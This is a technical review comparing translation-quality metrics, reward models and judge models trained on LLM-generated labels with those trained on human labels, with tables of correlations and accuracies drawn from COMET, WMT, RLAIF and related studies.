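GPT-4o annotated 20,703 Chinese-to-English segments and 10,121 English-to-German ones. For each language pair, Wang, Arnoult and Kamran trained two copies of a COMET model with default settings, one on GPT-4o's scores and the other on human scores. The model takes the source and the translation as input, but no reference. They tested the copies against human scores for 4,806 Chinese-to-English segments and 1,187 English-to-German ones.

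| Language pair | Correlation | Trained on human labels | Trained on GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | Pearson's r | 0.470 | 0.513 |
| Chinese to English | Spearman's rho | 0.410 | 0.381 |
| Chinese to English | Kendall's tau | 0.290 | 0.272 |
| English to German | Pearson's r | 0.503 | 0.447 |
| English to German | Spearman's rho | 0.325 | 0.188 |
| English to German | Kendall's tau | 0.243 | 0.137 |

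In German, the human-trained copy scored higher than the LLM-trained copy on every measure. Ignoring ties, their tau values mean that the human-trained copy ordered about 62% of pairs correctly and the LLM-trained copy about 57%. These results contradict the paper's description of the two kinds of training as on a par, and its report of a higher Pearson correlation for the LLM-trained copies in both language pairs. "On a par" does fit the Chinese-to-English results, where the differences are small and each copy leads on some measures.

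One reason for the German result may be that Wang, Arnoult and Kamran developed the prompt on Chinese. For German they replaced the two examples but kept the rest, including the rule for discarding weak errors. A rule that brings GPT-4o's error count close to the human count in one language pair may discard too many or too few errors in another.

Each copy was trained only once, so nobody knows how much the correlations would change with a different random start. Sampling error alone would be about 0.01 for each Chinese-to-English Pearson correlation and 0.02 for each German one if the segments were independent, and it is probably larger because they are not. A second training run could easily reverse the Chinese-to-English differences, but it would be less likely to close the German gap of 0.137 in rho. The human-trained copies probably also benefited because their training data shared annotators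 with the test set.

The COMET model trained on GPT-4o's scores agreed with human scores better than GPT-4o did. On 19,155 of the Chinese-to-English training segments, GPT-4o's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.40 and a rho of 0.27 with human scores. On the test segments, the COMET model had a Pearson correlation of 0.51 and a rho of 0.38. The two sets of segments differ, but we would expect this pattern if random errors in the labels average out in training.

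### Why Pearson and the rank correlations disagree

In the Chinese-to-English results, the LLM labels win by Pearson's r and lose by both rank correlations. Both outcomes can be right, because MQM scores are very uneven: most translations have few points and a small number have many. In this invented example, two evaluators predict the MQM points of six translations:

| Translation | Human points | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
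|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 6 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Pearson's r | | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Spearman's rho | | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| Kendall's tau | | 0.20 | 0.87 |

Evaluator A scores the two bad translations exactly right but puts the four good ones in reverse order. The reversal barely lowers Pearson's r, because the good translations differ by at most 3 points and the worst translation is 17 points away from them. Kendall's tau counts every reversed pair equally. Evaluator B orders the good translations perfectly but badly underestimates the worst translation, which lowers its r more than its tau.

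In the COMET experiment, 54% of the Chinese-to-English test segments had a quality score of 0.9 or more on a scale where 1 is best, so about 29% of all pairs consisted of two nearly perfect translations. In the German test set, more than two thirds of the segments scored that high, and nearly half of all pairs consisted of two such segments. How an evaluator orders the two translations in these pairs strongly affects rank correlations but hardly affects Pearson's r.

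A developer who wants to catch seriously bad translations before publication should give more weight to Pearson's r here, or directly measure how well the metric detects them. Rank correlations are more useful for choosing the best of several good translations.

### Good translations and poor ones

Wang, Arnoult and Kamran also split the test segments by quality score and calculated the correlations within each group:

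| Language pair and quality score | Segments | Pearson's r, human labels | Pearson's r, GPT-4o labels | Kendall's tau, human labels | Kendall's tau, GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, 0.9 to 1.0 | 2,592 | 0.019 | −0.157 | 0.016 | −0.085 |
| Chinese to English, 0.8 to 0.9 | 910 | 0.063 | −0.005 | 0.053 | 0.011 |
| Chinese to English, below 0.8 | 1,304 | 0.434 | 0.523 | 0.294 | 0.370 |
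| English to German, 0.9 to 1.0 | 796 | −0.041 | −0.135 | −0.004 | −0.131 |
| English to German, 0.8 to 0.9 | 145 | 0.055 | −0.034 | 0.007 | −0.032 |
| English to German, below 0.8 | 216 | 0.692 | 0.708 | 0.402 | 0.439 |

The LLM-trained copy did better on the poorest translations in both language pairs, though only slightly in German, and it did worse on the better translations in both pairs.

Correlations within a narrow group are misleadingly low, because the human scores vary less while the evaluator's errors stay as large. If u is the spread (standard deviation) of the human scores within the group divided by their spread over the whole test set, the expected correlation within the group is

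r_group = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This assumes that the evaluator's errors are equally large at every level of quality. If the overall r is 0.5 and a group's scores are a fifth as spread out as the full set's, r_group is only 0.11. The human-trained copies' near-zero correlations on good translations are therefore weak evidence that those copies are faulty.

In the top groups, the LLM-trained copies had correlations of −0.157 and −0.135, so among nearly perfect translations they tended to give lower scores to the ones that people rated higher. This looks like a systematic error, because a narrow range pulls correlations towards zero but does not make them negative, and these values are well beyond what sampling error would produce with this many segments.

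Wang, Arnoult and Kamran suggest that COMET learned more from GPT-4o's labels than from human labels, especially where there were many errors, because GPT-4o's labels are consistent and human annotators disagree so much. They compared the scores that pairs of annotators gave the same Chinese-to-English segments in 2022. Among the six pairs with at least 280 segments in common, the correlations ranged from −0.005 to 0.287.

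These figures are hard to reconcile with the main results. If two annotators' scores have a correlation of only 0.04, noise in the test labels should limit even a perfect evaluator to a correlation of about 0.2, yet all four COMET models exceeded 0.44. The shared segments are probably not typical of the test set. Noisy training labels can't explain why the copies trained on human labels did better on good translations.

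### Agreement on major and minor errors

A more likely explanation is that LLM annotations are least reliable for minor errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) tested this on a much larger scale, though without training an evaluator. It used public WMT data from 2023 and 2025 and its own test set, which covers 70 language pairs. The passages in that set are several paragraphs long, and two people annotated each one under MQM. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B annotated the same translations, following instructions adapted from the human annotators' guidelines.

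To compare an LLM with people, they put its annotations in place of each round of human annotations in turn, a method related to the replacement tests covered later, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha. This table counts the language pairs in which the LLM agreed with people significantly more, or significantly less, than people agreed with each other about MQM scores:

| LLM | LLM agreed more | LLM agreed less | No significant difference |
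|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 7 | 38 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25 | 11 | 34 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 18 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 | 55 | 12 |

Gemini's 25 wins are weaker evidence for LLM labels than they seem, because 20 of them came from language pairs without English, where people agreed with each other least. For nearly all of the 70 pairs, both kinds of agreement were below the usual minimum of 0.667. Almaghout and colleagues therefore warn against using these wins to justify replacing annotators.

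The results also depended on the scoring scheme. The 2025 WMT data uses error span annotation (ESA), in which annotators mark errors as major or minor without naming their type, then give an overall score from 0 to 100. On this data, Gemini agreed with the human annotators more than they agreed with each other in 8 of 44 combinations of language pair and domain, and less in 20.

The LLMs came closest to people on major errors. Almaghout and colleagues measured how often two annotators marked overlapping words with the same severity, using F1, which is 1 if every marked error has a match and 0 if none has:

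| Data and severity | Two people | An LLM and a person |
|---|---|---|
| WMT 2023, major errors | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.43 |
| WMT 2023, minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| 70 language pairs, major errors | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| 70 language pairs, minor errors | 0.27 | 0.15 to 0.19 |

On the WMT data, the best LLM agreed with people about major errors nearly as much as people agreed with each other, but about half as much on minor errors. For punctuation errors, the F1 between two people was 0.28, and the F1 between an LLM and a person was at most 0.06. On the 70 language pairs, Gemini agreed with people about major errors slightly more than people agreed with each other, but on minor errors every LLM agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

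This could explain the results for good and poor translations. Poor translations differ mainly in their major errors, which LLMs and people mark fairly similarly, so GPT-4o's labels would be good training data for ranking them. Good translations differ mostly in minor errors. Wang, Arnoult and Kamran do not specify how the 0-to-1 quality scores were calculated, but if they are MQM points on the common 25-point scale, a translation above 0.9 has at most two minor errors and no major ones. GPT-4o's labels for such translations would contain little useful information, particularly after the weakest errors were removed.

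This explanation is only a hypothesis, because the two studies used different LLMs, prompts and lengths of text. It also explains correlations near zero better than negative ones. Removing the minor errors from the human labels and retraining COMET would test it directly. If the human-trained copy then lost its lead on good translations, the minor errors in its labels would be the likely cause of that lead. The question matters more as translation improves because, as Almaghout and colleagues point out, minor errors increasingly distinguish the best systems from one another.

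### Languages with few annotators

LLM labels would be most valuable for languages in which human annotation is scarce. In *Learning Translation Quality Evaluation on Low Resource Languages from Large Language Models* (2023), Mohtashami, Verzetti and Rubenstein used an LLM to create synthetic training examples from ordinary text in the target language, and added these to existing training data. This improved a metric similar to BLEURT on lower-resource languages. They kept the existing data, so they did not test whether the LLM's examples could replace human labels.

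Gemini's wins on the 32 language pairs without English are weaker evidence of an advantage in low-resource languages than they appear. The pairs all combine German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, and an LLM has plenty of text to learn from in each of these languages. Almaghout and colleagues describe the pairs as mostly low-resource, but this fits only the supply of translations, which are less common between Korean and Japanese, for instance, than into English.

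The results are worse for less widely used languages. In the WMT 2025 data, neither people nor LLMs agreed much about translations into Maasai. For Bhojpuri, people agreed with each other far more than any LLM agreed with them.

The LLMs' clearest failure was on Egyptian Arabic. Almaghout and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. People followed the instructions and gave these a score of zero, and they agreed with each other with an alpha above 0.90. The LLMs had the same instructions but gave these translations high scores because the meaning was right, and their alpha with people was negative. An evaluator trained on the LLMs' labels would learn to reward the wrong variety of Arabic, and a developer would have trouble noticing the mistake without help from someone who reads Egyptian Arabic.

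An LLM can help find faults in human labels. For translations from English into Hindi and Thai, two rounds of human annotation had an alpha near or below zero. Gemini's labels agreed much more with one round than with the other, which suggests a problem in the round with lower agreement. A speaker of the language still has to decide which round is right.

Developers sometimes have no human labels. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe an entry to WMT's 2026 evaluation task that prompts GPT-5.4 for a score. They wanted to check it on Northern Sámi, which neither speaks, so they took 2,000 segments and damaged half with punctuation errors, missing or added words, and pieces of the source text. This gave them known labels, but only for crude errors that a good translation system would rarely make. They say this is nowhere near a real development set.

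### The labels behind current WMT metrics

Google's MetricX, one of the best-known learned metrics, still depends mainly on human labels. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) trained the 2025 version from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in two stages. The first stage used direct assessments (ratings from 0 to 100, mostly by non-experts). The second used an equal mix of direct assessments and expert MQM scores.

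Both stages also included a small share of synthetic examples. The developers produce translations with known faults, such as missing punctuation, missing content or fluent text unrelated to the source, and assign a score to each type of fault without using LLM judgements. *MetricX-24* (2024) introduced most of these types, after an earlier version had used only empty translations and copies of the reference. Synthetic examples can train the metric to recognise failures that are too rare in the human data, but they can't train it to predict which of two competent translations people prefer.

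The kind of human label also had a clear effect. When Juraska and colleagues trained only on direct assessments, the metric ordered 50.4% of English-to-German pairs correctly, by the accuracy measure that gives credit for ties. Training only on MQM scores raised this to 54.7%, and the two-stage method reached 55.7%. For English to Spanish, the gain from MQM was much smaller, from 68.5% to 68.8%. They ran each version once, as in the COMET experiment.

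Training on human labels did not protect metrics from a change of test material. WMT's 2025 test used longer and deliberately difficult texts in a wider range of languages. These results, which Lavie reports, are averages over the 14 language pairs with reference translations:

| Evaluator | How it works | System level (SPA) | Item level (accuracy with ties) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted LLM | 0.849 | 0.489 |
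| Claude 4 | Prompted LLM | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity to a reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Shared character sequences | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained on human labels | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on human labels | 0.709 | 0.539 |

The two trained metrics scored lower than chrF, a simple count of shared character sequences, at both levels. At system level, this was partly because some developers had optimised their translation systems against such metrics. On a selection of systems meant to address this, COMET-22's score rose to 0.770 and MetricX-25's to 0.756, while chrF's barely changed. The organisers could not fully explain the rest.

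In 2026 prompted LLMs led at both system and item level. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, has a table of some of the WMT26 results for eight language pairs. Gemini 3.6 Flash had an SPA of 0.924, compared with 0.890 for chrF and 0.862 for COMET-22. Its item-level score was 0.736, compared with 0.601 for chrF and 0.610 for COMET-22. The trained metrics in the table date from 2022 and 2023, so it is a poor guide to how well a newly trained metric would do. Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme gives the official findings the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", which suggests that smaller models were not far behind.

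The change at item level probably has other causes besides better LLMs. The 2025 measure counted correctly ordered pairs, while the 2026 measure is a Pearson correlation of score differences, which gives large differences more weight. If LLMs judge serious errors better than slight ones, the new measure would favour them. WMT26 (2026) also used a new form of human annotation, and its reference translations were edited machine output or synthetically generated rather than written from scratch.

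The Hunyuan team also compared an LLM-based judge with ten annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. The judge, which averages scores from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, agreed with an expert-revised standard on 59.9% of pairs. The annotators averaged 54.7%, even though the standard was built from their own scores, but three of them did better than the judge. The judge's scores varied much less between runs than scores varied between annotators, which suggests that it is consistent but not that it is accurate. The pairwise result suggests that LLM labels for this language pair can now be about as accurate as a typical annotator's. Retraining COMET on labels like these would show whether they also fix the weakness on nearly perfect translations.

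## Reward models and judge models trained on AI preferences

COMET mostly learns from scores, but many evaluators of chatbot answers learn from preferences between two answers to the same prompt. A reward model scores each answer separately, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot, called the policy, so that its answers score higher. A judge model reads both answers together and writes a verdict, often after some reasoning. Both kinds of model can learn from preferences given by humans or by an LLM.

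### Testing on pairs

Because a reward model's scores have no fixed zero, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends testing reward models by their pairwise accuracy on held-out preferences, their calibration and their effect on later training. Most preference data also has only two answers per prompt, so there is no longer ranking to correlate. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives the usual definition:

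accuracy = (C + T/2) / (all pairs)

C is the number of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, and T is the number in which both answers get the same score. Because ties get half credit, a model that scores every answer equally gets 50%, and 2 × accuracy − 1 exactly equals Kendall's tau for these pairs.

RewardBench sorts its pairs into four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. In many pairs, one answer is better by construction, as when working code is paired with buggy code. A high score shows that an evaluator can spot such faults, which is related to, but not the same as, agreeing with people's preferences.

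Accuracy can be much lower on votes from real use. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with people's votes on prompts from a chatbot arena, excluding ties. The public model picked the response people preferred in 57.3% of coding pairs and 70.8% of maths pairs. The proprietary model did so in 73.9% and 87.5%.

### The same pairs with two sets of labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) kept the texts the same and changed the labels, a comparison that was missing from the work on CSEM. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and RLAIF uses AI feedback instead.

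One of their data sets has 92,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. In the other two, with more than 40,000 comparisons each, people chose the more helpful or the more harmless of two chatbot answers. PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, then judged the same pairs. Lee and colleagues took the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2", repeated the question with the order swapped, and averaged the results. If the first summary gets 0.7 in one order and 0.5 in the other, the label p is 0.6. The reward model's loss is

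−p log σ(s₁ − s₂) − (1 − p) log σ(s₂ − s₁)

The loss is lowest when σ(s₁ − s₂) equals the label p, so a label of 0.6 trains the model to score the first summary only slightly higher than the second. With human labels, p is always 0 or 1.

The reward models were versions of PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model. On held-out human preferences, human labels gave the more accurate reward model in all three tasks:

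| Task | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, LLM labels | Tau, human labels | Tau, LLM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 79.3% | 74.2% | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% | 0.44 | 0.39 |

The two summarisation models started from different weights. The human-trained one started from PaLM 2 XS, and the LLM-trained one from a copy that Lee and colleagues had already fine-tuned to write Reddit summaries. They also tried the other two combinations, and the results show that the starting point doesn't explain the gap. Human labels lead by 6.3 points (79.3% against 73.0%) when both models start from PaLM 2 XS, and by 4.5 points (78.7% against 74.2%) when both start from the fine-tuned copy.

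Chance could explain some of the harmlessness gap, because that test set has at most 2,000 pairs and each accuracy therefore has a standard error of at least 1 point. The helpfulness gap of 8.2 points is too large to be due to chance. But the human-trained models had the advantage of being tested on labels from the same source as their training labels, which is why Lee and colleagues call the pattern natural.

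The wording of the labelling prompt mattered about as much as the choice between people and an LLM. The 74.2% comes from a detailed prompt that asked PaLM 2 L to reason before choosing. With a short prompt and no reasoning, the LLM-trained reward model reached 77.9%, only 1.4 points below the human-trained one, even though the short prompt's labels agreed with people slightly less often (76.1% against 78.0%, on pairs where the human annotators were confident). A possible explanation is that an LLM that has written an argument for one summary may give it a probability close to 1, so the soft labels would no longer show which pairs were close. Lee and colleagues did not test this.

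They also estimated that a label cost $0.06 from GPT-4 and $0.67 from a person, at 2023 prices. The table compares equal numbers of labels, so it doesn't account for the LLM's main advantage, which is its lower price. A developer could have labeled about eleven pairs with GPT-4 for the price of one human label.

### Less accurate reward models, equally good policies

Lee and colleagues next used the reward models to train policies. In direct comparisons, people preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to the RLHF policy's 50% of the time and its helpful answers 52% of the time. Adjusted for length, these figures were 47% and 50%. The RLAIF policy's answers were harmless 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the RLHF policy and 64% for the model before reinforcement learning.

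A less accurate reward model can produce an equally good policy for several reasons. Part of the human-trained model's lead may come from matching its annotators' habits, which would help less when other people judge the policy. Reinforcement learning also combines scores from thousands of prompts, so random errors in the reward partly cancel. The two reward models may also differ less, or in another way, on the policy's new answers than on the test pairs. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that its main evaluator's 79% agreement with votes on pairs of stories does not establish agreement with people about the stories a policy writes after training against that evaluator.

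However, the policy comparison was not very sensitive to label quality. In one experiment, PaLM 2 XS supplied the labels instead of PaLM 2 L. It was a poor labeller, choosing the same position in 56% of pairs after the summaries had switched places, and the reward model trained on its labels was only 66.4% accurate. Still, people preferred the resulting policy's summaries to those of the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with PaLM 2 L's labels. Adjusted for length, both figures were 59%. A difference of nearly 8 points in reward model accuracy barely changed how often people preferred the policies' summaries, so equally preferred policies are weak evidence that human and LLM labels are equally good.

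Two details of the training also made the policies more similar. The objective penalised each policy for moving far from the shared starting model. LLM judgement also influenced both sides of the comparison, because Lee and colleagues chose the final version of each policy, including the RLHF one, by asking an LLM which candidates beat the starting model and then reading roughly a dozen examples themselves.

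A more accurate reward model did not always produce a better policy. The short labelling prompt gave the more accurate reward model, at 77.9%, but people preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. The detailed prompt's labels had also agreed better with people, but two policies are too few to show that label agreement predicts which policy people will prefer.

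Below some level, accuracy clearly matters. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) trains LLM agents to handle private information appropriately. On 200 human comparisons, its untrained judges were 43% to 52% accurate, and using one as the reward made the policy worse. Training raised the judges' accuracy by 29 to 34 points. Showing an untrained judge people's annotations for each prompt also helped, and made it the strongest reward source in the study. Pairwise accuracy is therefore useful for rejecting bad reward models, but differences of a few points are a poor basis for choosing between decent ones.

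### Ratings instead of choices

PaLM 2 is an old labeller, and asking it to choose between two answers may not have been the best way to use it. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, asked newer LLMs either to choose between two answers or to rate each one separately, and checked how often the result matched the human preference. They used samples from the same three data sets:

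| Labeller and task | Rates each answer | Chooses between two |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B, summarisation | 79.3% | 72.8% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, helpfulness | 74.3% | 68.1% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, harmlessness | 81.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4, summarisation | 76.1% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4, helpfulness | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4, harmlessness | 79.1% | 55.6% |

Ratings agreed with people more often in every row. This fits the CSEM experiments, in which ChatGPT's star ratings were better training data than its comparisons. The low harmlessness figures in the last column may be partly due to the prompt, since PaLM 2 L reached about 70% on that task when it chose between responses.

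Llama's ratings matched human preferences about as often as the human-trained reward models in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* on summaries, and more often on harmlessness, though the test samples were different. He and colleagues used LLM ratings directly as rewards instead of training a reward model on them. Repeating the RLAIF comparison with ratings from a 2026 model would probably show a smaller gap, but these results don't show whether the gap would close.

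Getting rewards directly from the LLM can also work better than training a reward model on its choices. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 XS rate each new summary from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time (56% after adjustment for length) to those from a policy trained with a reward model based on PaLM 2 XS's choices. Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward model becoming stale, since it learns from the original policy's outputs and the policy's outputs drift away from these during training. The direct version also used ratings instead of choices, so the effect of staleness is hard to separate from the effect of using ratings.

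### Choosing which pairs people label

Adding LLM labels to human labels does not always help. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both sets of labels for the summaries. People preferred the policy trained with this reward model to the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% when the reward model used human labels alone, but the difference could be due to chance. If an LLM and a person disagree about a pair, training on both labels only makes the reward model less certain about it.

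Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, instead decide for each pair whose label to use. They built MultiPref, a data set of 10,000 instances that each have human and LLM labels. Picking one source per instance gives 2^10,000 possible training sets, so nobody can train a reward model on each and keep the best. Their method, HyPER, works in two steps:

1. A performance prediction model learns to estimate how well a reward model would do after training on a given mixture of human and LLM labels.
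2. A router selects the mixture with the best predicted performance, which determines the instances that go to people and those that go to the LLM.

On RewardBench, reward models trained on the selected mixtures did 7 to 13% better than those trained on either source alone. The method also worked with preference data it had not seen and with other base models. Prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns gained the most from human labels.

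A mixture of human and LLM labels can beat an all-human set only if some of the human labels are worse for training than the LLM's labels for the same instances. That is plausible for RewardBench, which often tests for faults that a hurried annotator would miss. The size of the gain depends on the test. HyPER chooses its mixture to maximise a particular metric, and the improvement was only 2 to 3% on other benchmarks, where the reward models picked the best of several answers.

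An LLM can also write the analyses while existing preference labels determine which ones to keep. For *RightDiff* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B lists the differences between two answers, writes a rubric, applies it and gives a verdict. The analysis is kept for training only if the verdict matches the existing label and every quotation appears word for word in the answers. Some of the labels have passed human checks, and others come from programs with deliberately inserted bugs. The filter removes many of the LLM's mistakes, but it probably also removes a disproportionate number of hard pairs, because those are the ones the LLM gets wrong.

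Developers can also combine a reward model with an LLM judge after training. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* uses a reward model trained on human preferences for pairs where it is confident, and sends the others to a prompted LLM. This worked much better than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the LLM.

### Judge models with and without human labels

Two judge models from 2024 scored similarly on RewardBench, although their developers took opposite approaches to labels. To train one of them, FLAMe, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (*Foundational Autoraters*, 2024) gathered 5.3 million human judgements from earlier research and converted them into 102 tasks with a common text format. They excluded labels from models such as GPT-4, partly because the labels may be wrong and partly because providers' terms can forbid using them to build a competing model.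 Some of the data are human judgements only in a loose sense, since the coding tasks pair correct programs with buggy ones.

Vu and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM-2-24B on this collection, and the resulting model scored 86.0% on RewardBench. Another 50 training steps on four sets of human preferences raised this to 87.8%, while the GPT-4 version available at the time scored 85.9%. The order and length of the answers also affected FLAMe less than they did popular prompted judges. Vu and colleagues add that FLAMe never judges its own answers, which avoids one source of the bias towards related models covered in a later section.

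*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov et al., 2024) used no human preferences. An LLM answered each of 20,582 user instructions that call for reasoning. For each one, it also wrote a similar but different instruction and answered that. If the user asked how to get coffee out of a wool carpet, the second answer might explain how to get it off a wooden table. The second answer reads well but is wrong for the original question, so the developers know the first is better without asking anyone.

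The judge being trained, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, learns from its own successful verdicts. It judges each pair 15 times with written reasoning, and one judgement that picks the right answer goes into the training set. After fine-tuning on these examples, the improved judge produces the next round of training data. The table shows RewardBench accuracy after five rounds, alongside two models trained on about 10,000 human-annotated examples from HelpSteer2:

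| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, untrained judge | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Judge trained on synthetic pairs | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Judge trained on human labels | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| Reward model trained on human labels | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |

The judge trained on synthetic pairs scored 2.7 points higher overall than the judge trained on human labels, mostly because it did better on Chat Hard. Many of the pairs in that category come from LLMBar, a test set in which the worse answer often responds to a slightly different instruction. The synthetic training pairs were built the same way, so this judge had been trained on similar examples. On Reasoning, the judge trained on human labels scored 5.7 points higher.

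The self-taught judge gained 13 points on RewardBench but improved less on tests against human judgements. On MT-Bench, it agreed with the human choice 78.9% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the untrained Llama. On HelpSteer2's validation data, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. Neither test included a judge trained on human labels, so these results don't show how much that training would have helped.

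FLAMe scores 87.8% on RewardBench and the self-taught judge 88.3%, so a developer can reach about 88% with either human or AI labels. These scores do not show which kind of label is better, because the two models also differ in base model, size and amount of data. An earlier comparison in the table is more closely controlled, because the reward model and the judge trained on HelpSteer2 both derive from Llama-3-70B. Their scores differ by 3.2 points, so the type of evaluator can matter as much as the labels.

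*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compares several types of evaluator, all trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper presents its method as a way to match human preferences, but one of its two training sets, UltraFeedback, consists of AI feedback, so the results are mainly useful for comparing kinds of evaluator. One model was an ordinary reward model. Another, STaR-DPO, wrote out its reasoning before each verdict and learned to favour reasoning that led to the labelled choice over reasoning that did not.

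On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the ordinary reward model and STaR-DPO were both about 74% accurate. On held-out pairs from the other training set, UltraInteract, which covers maths, code and logic, the ordinary reward model did better (about 94% against 90.2%). But on the Reasoning category of RewardBench, the reward model trained on UltraInteract did worse than random guessing, while STaR-DPO reached 87.2%. A Llama model that reasoned before judging, but had no additional training, reached 76.6%.

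This failure did not show up in held-out accuracy because the held-out pairs came from the same source as the training pairs. The accuracies in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* have the same limitation. They show which labels work better on texts like those in the training data, but the ranking might change on other kinds of text.

### Correcting for mistakes in LLM test labels

Some developers use LLM labels for testing as well as training, as Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did for their encoder that grades short answers. People disagreed with the LLM in 2.5% of checks, about 80 in all. In a third of these disagreements, the answer was ambiguous enough to justify either label. People had misread the answer in 19% of the disagreements, and the LLM had in 17%.

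Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also give a formula that estimates the evaluator's accuracy against human labels from its accuracy against LLM labels. Each label is either "correct" or "incorrect", so the evaluator can agree with a person in two ways. Either it matches the LLM and the LLM matches the person, or it differs from the LLM and the LLM differs from the person. If A_S is the evaluator's accuracy against the LLM's labels and ρ is the rate at which the LLM's labels match human ones, then

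A_H = A_S·ρ + (1 − A_S)(1 − ρ)

For questions about a given passage, the encoder's A_S was 89.2% and ρ was 97.5%, which gives an estimated accuracy against human labels (A_H) of 87.2%.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes independence, meaning that the evaluator is equally likely to match the LLM whether the LLM is right or wrong. An evaluator trained on the same LLM's labels could easily violate this assumption, because it learns the LLM's systematic mistakes. It could also violate the assumption in the other direction, by averaging out random mistakes and answering correctly where the LLM was wrong.

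Without the assumption, A_H can lie anywhere between A_S + ρ − 1 and 1 − |A_S − ρ|. For the encoder, that range is 86.7% to 91.7%. Even if the encoder copied every one of the LLM's mistakes, its true accuracy would be only half a point below the estimate, so the assumption can overstate its accuracy only slightly. The assumption matters much more for preferences. Suppose an LLM agrees with people on 78% of pairs and an evaluator agrees with the LLM on 80%. The formula gives 66.8%, but the possible range is 58% to 98%. With LLM test labels of that quality, a developer can learn very little about agreement with people, whatever correction they apply.

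### What eighty human labels can do

Many developers have neither thousands of human labels nor a labelling LLM they trust for their task. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small number of human labels to combine LLM judgements instead of training an evaluator from scratch. Given the task description and some human feedback, an LLM proposes 17 metrics, such as a prompted judge with a rubric for one quality. A search step selects 30 candidates from these and a bank of 48 existing metrics. A regression on the human labels then selects and weights the five candidates that best predict people's ratings.

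The table shows Kendall's tau with human feedback when Qwen3-32B runs the judges. The encoder in the last column is ModernBERT-large, fine-tuned on human labels:

| Task | One prompted judge | AutoMetrics | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence simplification | 0.294 | 0.316 | 0.076 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.334 | 0.342 | 0.039 |
| Product descriptions | 0.272 | 0.382 | 0.054 |
| Code completion | 0.025 | 0.145 | 0.049 |
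| Travel plans | 0.276 | 0.365 | 0.223 |

AutoMetrics has the highest tau in every row, but its advantage over a single prompted judge is often small or uncertain. Their 95% intervals overlap for every task except code completion, where the best existing metric reached a tau of 0.138 without any new judges. With GPT-4o-mini in place of Qwen, AutoMetrics had a tau of −0.034 on travel plans, which has only 72 examples.

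The encoder's results show the risk of fine-tuning on very few human labels. The product and travel tasks had 57 and 37 training examples. A regression over a handful of scores has far fewer parameters to estimate than an encoder, so it needs far fewer labels. In the three data sets large enough to test this, AutoMetrics stopped improving after about 80 labels. Further human labels would be better used to train or test an evaluator.

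The combined metrics can also serve as a reward. Ryan and colleagues used them to improve an airline booking agent, raising its completion rate on 25 test tasks from 60% to 72%. Optimising for the true success rate instead gave 68%, a difference of one task. This experiment did not use the 80 or so human labels, because the metrics were fitted to automatic checks of whether the agent succeeded. The metrics also lost accuracy when run by a different LLM from the one that produced them, so a team that switches to a newer judge has to refit them and should keep its human labels to do so.

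## LLM relevance labels and the ranking of search systems

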